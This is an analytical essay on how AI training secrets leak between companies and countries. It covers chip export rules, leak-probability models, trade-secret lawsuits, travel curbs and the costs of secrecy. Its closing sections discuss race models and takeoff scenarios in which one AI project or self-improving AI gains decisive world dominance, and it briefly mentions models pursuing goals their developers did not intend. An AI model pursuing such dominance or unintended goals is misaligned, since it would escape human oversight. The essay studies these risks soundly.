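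So the length of a lag is poor evidence of a leak. An arbitrary choice that the leader never published but that turned up in a rival's model would be better evidence, just as two pupils making the same odd mistake suggests cheating. Outsiders can rarely check for this, because the leaders keep their training methods secret.

### When followers run short of compute

Chinese developers cannot freely buy the best American chips, but they have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equal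 to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the H100's rated speed, so the rule would cover a cluster of that size.

The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. At the same time, the government formally dropped a never-enforced 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights.

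Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times reported on 26 November that, according to people familiar with the matter, the company expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. With a one-year interval, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year if each release still brought only six months' worth of the leaders' progress. If the longer wait let it advance twice as far with each release, its lag on release days would stay the same, but its average lag would grow by three months because its newest model would be older on average.

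The forecast comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete loss of access, and a company in Moonshot's position might want to exaggerate the harm. But the forecast fits what Mertens and colleagues found. Moonshot would still have its engineers, the published literature and whatever it can learn from its rivals, yet it expects to move at half the speed. The Soviet bomb programme was in a similar position when it had the American design but not enough uranium. Information still matters to these companies, though, since better safeguards against distillation reportedly helped to delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

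Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or use domestic ones. Epoch thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but it is much less sure about later years, when China may make better chips of its own. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap may be widening.

If the rule works, it will cut followers' access to compute but do little to stop them reading papers or hiring each other's engineers. A longer lag in 2027 would then suggest that access to compute had been keeping them close. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were making their models harder to distil during the same months, which could also lengthen the lag.

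## Why do laws and security measures slow leaks without stopping them?

Dividing secrets into compartments helps because fewer people can leak each one. If N people know a secret, and each has the same chance p of leaking it in a given year, whatever the others do, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In the earlier example p was 0.1%, which gave a yearly chance of a leak of about 5% for 50 people and 63% for 1,000. At those odds, one person would keep the secret for 1,000 years on average, but a company with 1,000 such people would lose it in about a year. The risk grows with time in the same way as with headcount, so 50 people keeping a secret for 20 years run the same risk as 1,000 people keeping it for one year.

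In practice, people do not leak independently. A round of layoffs or a rival's recruiting drive can raise everyone's temptation at once. Suppose there is no risk in half of all years, and each person's chance of leaking, p, is 0.2% in the other half. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 people in any one year falls from 63% to 43%, because the leaks bunch together in the bad years. The formula also ignores how useful a leak is to the person who receives it, so a remark to a relative who doesn't understand it counts the same as a briefing for a rival's chief engineer.

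The size of the group may also affect p. If only 20 colleagues know a secret, each may be deterred from leaking it by knowing that investigators would have few suspects, so small compartments may work better than the formula suggests.

### Estimating how often people leak

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate p from three secrets that came out, to show that a plot as large as a faked Moon landing would have been exposed long ago. His cases were PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and bad forensic work at the FBI. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the time until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then. The last column below applies his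 estimates to a secret that 1,000 people know, using the formula above.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p | Yearly chance of a leak among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% | 0.4% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% | 0.4% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% | 22% |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest, but still only a quarter of the 0.1% assumed above. At the lowest estimate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% risk of exposure, compared with only about 42 people at the highest.

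The philosopher Kurtis Hagen thinks these numbers support very little. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), he points out that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that did not. The list of technology races has the same gap. The three cases also differ greatly. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so the study was hardly secret in the usual sense. Grimes also counted each agency's whole staff as knowing the secret. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher. Grimes conceded that using exposed cases might bias the result, but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for any bias.

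Grimes also made a mathematical error. He used the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks in a year, which wrongly caps that average at 1. For 1,000 people who each have a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, this lowers the calculated first-year risk from 63% to 47%. Under his model, no secret can reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years, however many people know it. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also criticised the calculations, and a commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values for p "completely unsupportable".

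Nobody has a reliable figure for p, and a figure from government scandals might not apply to technology. The people who exposed these three secrets wanted to stop something they thought wrong, and some took great risks to do it, but an engineer can leak a training method just by trying to impress people over dinner. Grimes's advice to keep the group small is more reliable than his estimates, because when the risk is low, halving the number of people roughly halves the risk, whatever p is.

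### Why taking is easier than guarding

A defender has to stop every attempt, while a thief may need only one to work. If a developer stops 99% of attempts and rivals make 100 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The thief's advantage shrinks when the thief needs several things at once. If a method is useless without five separately guarded pieces, and the thief has a 63% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all five is only about 10%. Dividing a secret into separately guarded pieces therefore helps, although many insights are too small to divide.

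A company whose files are copied still has the originals, so it may not notice the theft. Google found Linwei Ding's first uploads about 19 months after he made them. A company that doesn't know what a rival has taken can't change its plans, warn its partners or go to court.

Nobody can undo a leak, either. In Grimes's first version, some curves wrongly showed the chance that a secret had come out rising for years and then falling as the people who knew it died. He fixed the equations five weeks later, and the curves in *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) only rise. A security measure can therefore reduce the risk in future years, but it does nothing about a secret that has already leaked.

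### What a trade secret claim has to show

Trade secret law protects particular pieces of information, but not an employee's general skill. The owner must identify the secret and show that someone took or used it improperly. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can't bar a person from a new job merely because of what she knows. In practice, the owner's main difficulty is that the rival holds most of the evidence.

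Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that eight former employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, she found no facts in the complaint to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged the theft, or that anyone had used the secrets once they worked there.

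xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about a presentation that one of its senior engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It said OpenAI wanted to know how xAI had trained Grok 4, because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June, and xAI may not file it again. MyJoyOnline's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, a Reuters report, says she considered it routine to ask candidates about their past work. A contrary ruling, she wrote, could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI was also suing Li himself, who denied wrongdoing, and that case was still open in June.

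The ruling shows that a company can do little about what its engineers say in job interviews unless it already has evidence of what the other side asked for. It leaves open whether OpenAI learned anything. A few good questions about which experiments a candidate is proud of could reveal which approach worked, and they would look much like an ordinary interview.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple has done better because it could point to files, though its case concerns consumer hardware, not AI models. It sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, alleging "a coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level" (BNN Bloomberg, *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*, 2026). Apple says that Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who now runs OpenAI's hardware work, pushed job candidates to share confidential details. It also says that Chang Liu, an engineer,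 kept his work laptop and used it to download protected material. OpenAI replied in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets.

According to Stanford Law School's *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the law professor Mark Lemley said that it was legal in California for OpenAI to hire hundreds of Apple's employees, but that OpenAI would have a problem if they had brought documents and it was using them.

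Even Apple had trouble saying exactly what it had lost. In August, iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because Apple had not identified the specific secrets. In October, Judge Edward Davila gave Apple early access to some evidence, including copies of devices and the guides OpenAI used to interview Apple's staff. He did so partly because evidence might disappear, and he called Apple's worries about preserving it "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. But TuttoTech's *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026) reports that he found one of Apple's categories, "Apple Originated Information", too vague to rule on. He also refused to give Apple early access to OpenAI's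 research on batteries and metal finishes.

At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and the judge can enforce that promise. OpenAI also has to copy the devices of 14 employees for examination. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*, this gave Apple most of what it wanted.

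On 30 November, after OpenAI had handed over evidence, Apple raised its claim to at least 481 stolen secrets. *Apple Says Ex-VP Stole Files To Build OpenAI Hardware* (Clough, 2026) reports that Apple credits the early exchange of evidence for the list. *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* (Mekelburg) reports Apple's allegation that Tan moved tens of thousands of confidential files, and his whole work email account, to a personal computer. OpenAI had countersued three days earlier, accusing Apple of stealing its secrets and of trapping employees with unfair agreements. OpenAI says that a worker who left Apple to join it and then went back had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. Neither company had proved its case by the start of December.

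Apple waited three months for OpenAI's promise, which is quick for a court. But in early 2026, open-weight models were only about four months behind the best models on Epoch AI's index, so an AI developer that got the same protection in the same time might have lost most of the benefit. The promise also can't cover everything an engineer has learned. If she knows that a material failed at Apple, she won't suggest it at OpenAI, and a forensic examiner can't detect that omission.

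Lawsuits probably slow leaks more by deterring people than by recovering secrets. After Apple's suit, a careful company will tell new hires to bring nothing from their old employer and tell interviewers what not to ask. That should reduce the copying of files, which leaves evidence. It will do less to stop people from sharing secrets in conversation, and nobody seems to have measured either effect.

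### When an explanation counts as an export

The United States also controls some technical information through its export rules, the Export Administration Regulations. If a company lets a foreign national in the United States see controlled technology or source code, or explains the technology to them aloud, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export, and the company may need a licence for it. Permanent residents of the United States and refugees are exempt.

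Export controls leave out most published information, including papers, talks at open conferences and anything freely available online. They also exempt fundamental research, which is research that scientists intend to publish and are free to publish. A university group can therefore discuss such work with foreign students without a licence, while a company with a secret method on the control list may need one to share it with its own foreign staff.

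That list had an entry for AI model weights for nearly two years. The Commerce Department created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except open-weight models. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied countries, the department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster recounts. It removed the entry on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that tightened access to chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the department also removed a related provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

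The export control on model weights would have done little against theft, because thieves would have ignored the licence requirement. It would mainly have restricted developers, for example when they wanted to put a model in a foreign data centre. That could have kept weights out of some poorly guarded buildings abroad, but it would not have improved security at home. Broader bans still apply, such as those on helping foreign weapons programmes. For AI, American export policy now relies mostly on controlling chips, which have to be physically shipped.

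The deemed export rule, like Britain's old laws on artificers, is hard to enforce because it covers conversations that no official hears. A company can check the nationality of everyone it gives access to a file, but not of everyone those people talk to. The rule also sorts people by citizenship, which is a poor guide to who will leak. Ding's case suggests that leaks often come from people the company had good reason to trust with the files.

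### China's limits on travel

China has tried to keep its leading AI staff at home. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times in May 2026, said that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Some engineers had previously only had to report their travel plans. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, but applying such limits to private companies was unusual. Officials chose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country as well as their rank.

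The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) says that the limits later spread to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who need approval even for short trips. Both reports rely on unnamed people, and the ministry responsible did not comment, so it is unclear how many people the rules cover. The government has been more open about separate travel restrictions that took effect on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report, says these include exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

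Officials became more worried after Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. China ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country.

A modern state can enforce a travel ban much better than eighteenth-century Britain could. It has passports and a list of names, whereas a British customs officer had to guess which passenger could build a spinning machine. But DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and DeepSeek has explained in print how it trained R1. China's ban can protect only what they leave out, which is mostly unpublished plans and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge travels mainly with people, so restricting their travel makes sense if China wants to protect anything. The ban may also drive some of that knowledge away. Bloomberg reports that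 ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough for anyone to stop them.

### Secrecy as delay

If leaks will happen anyway, it makes more sense to ask how long a security measure delays a rival than whether it works. That delay depends on how soon the rival would have found the secret by itself.

Suppose that 1,000 people know a training method and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it to a rival in a year, so that the first leak comes after about 12 months on average. Suppose also that the rival is working on the same problem and would need another 12 months on average to solve it alone, with the same chance of success in any month. The rival gets the method from whichever comes first. The two rates add up, so the average wait is

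1 / (1/12 + 1/12) = 6 months

| People who know the method | Average time until a leak | Average time until the rival has the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 500 | 24 months | 8 months |
| 50 | 20 years | 11.4 months |
| Nobody ever leaks | Never | 12 months |

Cutting the group from 1,000 people to 50 almost doubles the wait, and after that even perfect secrecy would add only a couple of weeks. These numbers are invented, but secrecy can't in fact delay a rival for longer than the rival needs to make the discovery itself. Secrecy therefore achieves less when more rivals are working on the problem.

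A few months' lead can still be valuable. If methods improve threefold a year (the rounded figure in RAND's study of insights), an extra 5.4 months' lead on every method would be equivalent to having about 1.6 times as much compute. The gain from one company's secrets alone would probably be smaller.

A leak need not be a failure if it comes late enough. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many secret plans need only temporary and imperfect secrecy, because they have succeeded by the time anyone finds out. A developer could set a similar target for each thing it guards. It could aim to keep a training method secret until competitors would probably have found it anyway, and to keep weights safe until an equally good model is free to download, which in 2026 usually meant four to eight months after release. That is far easier than keeping weights safe forever, though Ding copied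 files from Google for more than eight months before anyone there noticed. If the leader pulls further ahead, it will have to guard its weights for longer, and rivals will have more reason to steal them.

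## What does secrecy cost those who keep it?

If a company shows a training method to only 50 of its 1,000 engineers, 950 fewer people can leak the method, but 950 fewer can notice a mistake in it. If each person who sees the method independently has a 5% chance of spotting a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of N people spots it is 1 − 0.95^N, which has the same form as the formula for leaks. The table compares this chance with the risk of a leak, again assuming a 0.1% yearly chance per person.

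| People who know the method | Chance that someone spots the flaw | Yearly chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

With these invented numbers, the company gains a lot by widening the group from 10 people to 50 and very little by widening it further. But it has to pick the right 50. The engineer who would have seen the flaw may be working on something that seems unrelated, and nobody in the group knows to ask her.

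### The argument over compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Groves called the separation of groups "the very heart of security". He believed it also made people work faster by keeping them from getting distracted by other people's problems, but many of his scientists thought it slowed them down. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, complained about the rules repeatedly. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, quit in 1943 after about six weeks and objected to the security policy in his resignation letter.

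Los Alamos ended up with a compromise in which the Army cut the laboratory off from outsiders, but Robert Oppenheimer let the scientists talk fairly freely inside it. He also held a regular colloquium where they heard about problems in other divisions. Groves disliked the colloquium but put up with it.

The physicist Richard Feynman later described a danger that arose under stricter secrecy rules at Oak Ridge. Workers there were storing uranium dissolved in water, and nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, which lets much less uranium start a chain reaction. A visitor from Los Alamos noticed the problem, and the Army had to let Feynman explain some of the physics before the engineers could make the plant safe.

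Feynman also told of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they solved nine in three months. That is nine times the rate, but the figures come from Feynman's memory some thirty years later, and the soldiers had also found better ways of working.

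The openness of Los Alamos also helped its spies. Klaus Fuchs could learn more about the bomb than his own calculations required. Limiting scientists to the information they needed for their work would not have kept him from learning about implosion, though, because he was working on it.

### What happened to inventions that the government sealed

The effects of secrecy are easier to measure in American patents from the Second World War than in the Manhattan Project, which can't be rerun under different rules. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and it suspended the application while the order lasted. Applicants who disobeyed could face two years in prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counts about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. They covered radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber,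 among other things.

Officials chose important inventions to seal, so a simple comparison between secret and ordinary patents would be misleading. Gross instead compared inventions that stayed secret for different lengths of time. The government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 could have been secret for about five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. To account for other wartime changes, he compared each year's secret patents with ordinary ones from the same year and technology class.

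Later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940, but only if the secret patent's applicant had no contract with the government's wartime research office. Gross found no effect among contractors or in the full sample. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, particularly with military suppliers, which may be why secrecy affected their inventions less.

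The gap in citations appeared in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed later inventions without causing earlier ones to be forgotten. Patent examiners probably chose most of these citations, which therefore mainly show how closely a later invention resembled an earlier one.

Firms also moved away from the fields in which the government had sealed their work. For every 10% of a firm's wartime applications in a field that the government sealed, the firm was about 3 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s. The drop was about 7 points for firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war. Some effect lasted through 1960. These firms may have kept inventing in those fields without applying for patents, but Gross thinks this is less likely, because large firms would find that switch easier, yet their patenting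 changed less.

Some firms probably lost sales because of secrecy too. Gross searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy appeared in the catalogues, but almost no terms from secret patents appeared there in 1944 or 1946.

The secrecy orders kept the inventions out of public view. New terms from the secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945. This doesn't show whether foreign spies had obtained the inventions earlier. We also don't know how much the orders slowed American invention overall, because the fields with the most orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

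### Scientists cut off from foreign research

After the First World War began in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost touch with those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. Foreign journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. When the war ended, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the damage using papers from 160 leading journals. The share of citations going to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Citations to the other camp's pre-war papers did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists had not seen the new work, rather than refused to cite it.

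The researchers then compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign work with those who had relied on the best work from home. They estimate that American biochemists, who had depended on research from the other camp, published about 30% less after 1914 relative to American biologists, who had not. Scientists in fields that had depended on foreign research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

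War disrupts science in many other ways, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for changes specific to each field within each camp, and when they left out chemists, the scientists most involved in weapons work. Losing access to the top 1% of research did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%. The more productive half of scientists also lost far more output than the rest. So such a split may do the most harm to the people a leading project depends on.

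These scientists lost access to other people's results, though, while a company that hides its own work can still read other companies' work unless they stop publishing too. The leading American AI companies now publish less, so each has lost some of what it might have learned from the others' papers.

### Who pays?

Secrecy slows a company's own work, lets errors go unnoticed, and leads some researchers to turn down its offers because they want to publish. It also holds back outsiders. Several rivals may each spend months on an experiment that the company already knows will fail, and nobody outside can improve on a method they have never seen.

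The company may even benefit from the harm its secrecy does to outsiders. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied 19 programming contests in which people tried to improve on the best solution to a hard problem. Early contests showed every solution to everyone, while later ones hid them for the first two days. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see each other's solutions. When solutions were hidden, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell steeply.

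Many of the extra records were probably small refinements, so 2.3 times as many records did not necessarily mean 2.3 times as much progress. But the pattern suggests that secrecy can slow a whole field and still help the leader stay in front. A company that cares mainly about its position will therefore keep more secrets than would be best for technical progress.

A company may keep too few secrets about dangerous knowledge, because other people bear most of the harm if it leaks. If criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, for example, most of the harm falls on patients.

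### Is a race safer when rivals know each other's progress?

Everyone would also suffer if competition led a developer to release a dangerous AI system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this risk depends on what competitors know about each other.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is larger, capability matters more and skipping precautions helps less.

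If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team wins and needs only enough speed to stop the second team from trying to overtake it. With a lead of Δ in capability, it chooses

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

At e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 has a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, while a team with a lead of 1 or more can take every precaution. This is the clearest argument that a large lead makes a race safer.

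The next table gives the overall chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing, even about their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but it poorly describes a company that constantly tests its models. Such a company knows its own progress and can only hide it from rivals, so the last two columns are the ones to compare. They show that hiding progress makes the race safer when enmity is high and skill matters a good deal, but more dangerous when enmity is low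 and skill matters less.

The model also leaves out luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn at partly random speeds, so the one behind may catch up. Each can deploy a risky technology now or wait to understand it better. The state behind holds back if enmity is moderate or if it has little hope of winning, and in those cases the risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the state is only somewhat behind, it may gamble on an unsafe version, and catching up makes it less reckless. In that case, a leak that closed the gap could reduce the danger.

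*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies choosing how fast to move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months when they compete, and would take 69 months under the common rule on research effort that best served all three. If each company immediately published all its findings, none could get ahead. They would then choose the slower pace without a rule, because speeding up would no longer win them anything and each would bear all the added risk.

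Gan took the 18 months from a scenario rather than estimating it from data. He also held safety effort fixed, so his result doesn't show whether companies that share everything would still skimp on precautions. Real companies publish late and withhold some things. A partial leak could shrink a lead without removing the prize for winning, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that makes a race with public information more dangerous.

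### Would stopping spies make AI safer?

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the Manhattan Project's spies, argues that people worried about AI safety should oppose espionage even if they don't care which project wins. Espionage shrinks the leading project's advantage, which leaves less room for caution, and its discovery makes the rivals more hostile. The discovery of a Soviet atomic spy in 1946, for example, may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely.

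A commenter objected that a lead makes a project cautious only if the project knows it is ahead. Without spies, each side might assume the other was at least as far along, and so hurry or consider drastic action against it. Gan cites a similar result from a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden.

The essay's author replied that a project can keep its methods secret while its general level of ability is public. Something similar happened with long-range missiles in 1961. Soviet secrecy had fed fears that the United States was falling far behind, but photographs from American spy satellites showed that the Soviet Union had very few missiles, without showing how to build them.

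But knowing the truth doesn't guarantee restraint. The United States went on to build hundreds of missiles. Fear of a German bomb had also helped start the Manhattan Project, but work continued at full speed even after American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was not close to having one.

The commenter also asked how rivals could make honest disclosures that the other side would believe. Public tests of AI models help, but they miss whatever a company has not released. An outside inspector could see more, but might also leak what they see.

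Measures against spies can make AI less safe. If a company hides how its models work, outside researchers are less likely to notice that one is pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and other companies may not hear about a safety method that works. Strict background checks may also send good researchers to less careful competitors. In the 1950s the United States deported the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven suspicions of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

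The case for opposing espionage is therefore strongest when a leader knows it is ahead and would use the time for safety work. It is weaker if the leader would use that time to develop AI faster, or if secrecy keeps both sides from knowing who is ahead.

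## Could a single project keep its lead?

A leading project can use its lead to work on safety only if it stays ahead long enough. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for technological and other advantages great enough to allow complete world domination. He thought this depended mainly on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

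### Takeoff speed and the usual lag

Bostrom's table of technology races suggested that the second project usually trails the first by a few months to a few years. If takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else started. If it lasted many years or decades, several projects would go through it together and none would get far enough ahead to dominate. For lengths in between, he thought either outcome was possible.

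A leader can still win when takeoffs overlap if progress speeds up towards the end. Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff with a rival six months behind. The leader's AI takes nine months to reach what he called the crossover, where it does more to improve itself than its developers and everyone else combined, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

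He summed up the dynamics in one equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In one illustration, ability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. After that, the AI's own work adds to the outside effort, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold within about 18 months of the crossover. The table adds a rival that follows the same path six months later, with the leader's ability at the crossover set to 1.

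| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader's ability | Rival's ability | Leader ÷ rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 7.9 |

The lag is six months in every row, but the leader goes from slightly better than the follower to almost eight times as capable. Bostrom's curve reaches infinity at month 18, so it must stop applying before then. He offered it only as an illustration, and it doesn't account for leaks.

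Bostrom compared imitation to a headwind that slows the leader and helps those behind. He thought this effect might weaken once the gap got very large, because a follower too far back may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity would predict. Elsewhere he suggested that information leaks faster as a leader pulls ahead. Both could be true if leaks increase with the gap up to some point, beyond which the follower can't use them. Nobody has measured where that point lies for AI.

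### One system improving itself, or many sharing discoveries?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about much the same thing since 2008. Both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very fast. Yudkowsky thought the growth could come from a single AI improving itself over weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else. Hanson expected many projects to improve together by trading with one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people built on one another's inventions over decades.

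They disagreed partly about how useful one project's discoveries would be to another. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI researchers in 2008 built their systems in very different ways. Even if two AIs had the same design, he argued, each would form its own internal idea of an apple, and neither could read the other's. An AI that improved its own code would have trouble selling the improvement to an AI with different code, so its gains would stay within the project and compound.

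Hanson replied that most new technologies begin in many competing forms and then settle on a standard one, after which people can share parts. He also doubted that a single brilliant design could put one project far ahead. In remarks quoted in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), he said that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice among reasonable overall designs make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered much more.

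*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, compared the predictions that events had tested and concluded that Hanson did somewhat better overall. In Hanson's favor, AI developers settled on neural networks, and largely on the transformer. They can now adapt a language model to handle images, and can sometimes merge two versions of a model by averaging their weights. Hanson also gave computing power more importance than Yudkowsky, who guessed that a 2008 desktop could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's. But Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts which Hanson thought promising, would not lead to capable AI.

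Standard designs make a leak more valuable, because a method that improves one company's transformer will probably improve its rivals' too. Yudkowsky expected incompatible designs to protect a leader, but designs are standard, so a leader has to rely on secrecy. The review can't settle his main claim, though, because people did nearly all the research in the period it covers.

### Using everyone's discoveries and sharing none

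Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might pull ahead even if Hanson was right about gradual, widespread progress. People often object that a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project can use its own secret discoveries plus everything public.

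Suppose there are ten projects. The leader makes 12 discoveries a year, and each of its nine rivals makes 10 and publishes half of them. The table gives the number of new discoveries available to each project after a year.

| What the leader does | Leader can use | Each rival can use |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes half of its discoveries | 57 | 56 |
| Publishes nothing | 57 | 50 |
| Publishes nothing, but half of its secrets leak to everyone | 57 | 56 |

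The leader makes less than an eighth of all the discoveries, but it gains seven a year on every rival by publishing nothing. It can use 57 discoveries whether or not it publishes, so secrecy helps it only by depriving the others, and leaks can undo most of that effect.

Kokotajlo then asked how large a lead would have to be. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could probably have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. If AI made progress 10 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be equivalent to those 30 years, and at 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough. He thought there was a 30% or higher chance that a single project would get such an advantage, even if progress was gradual.

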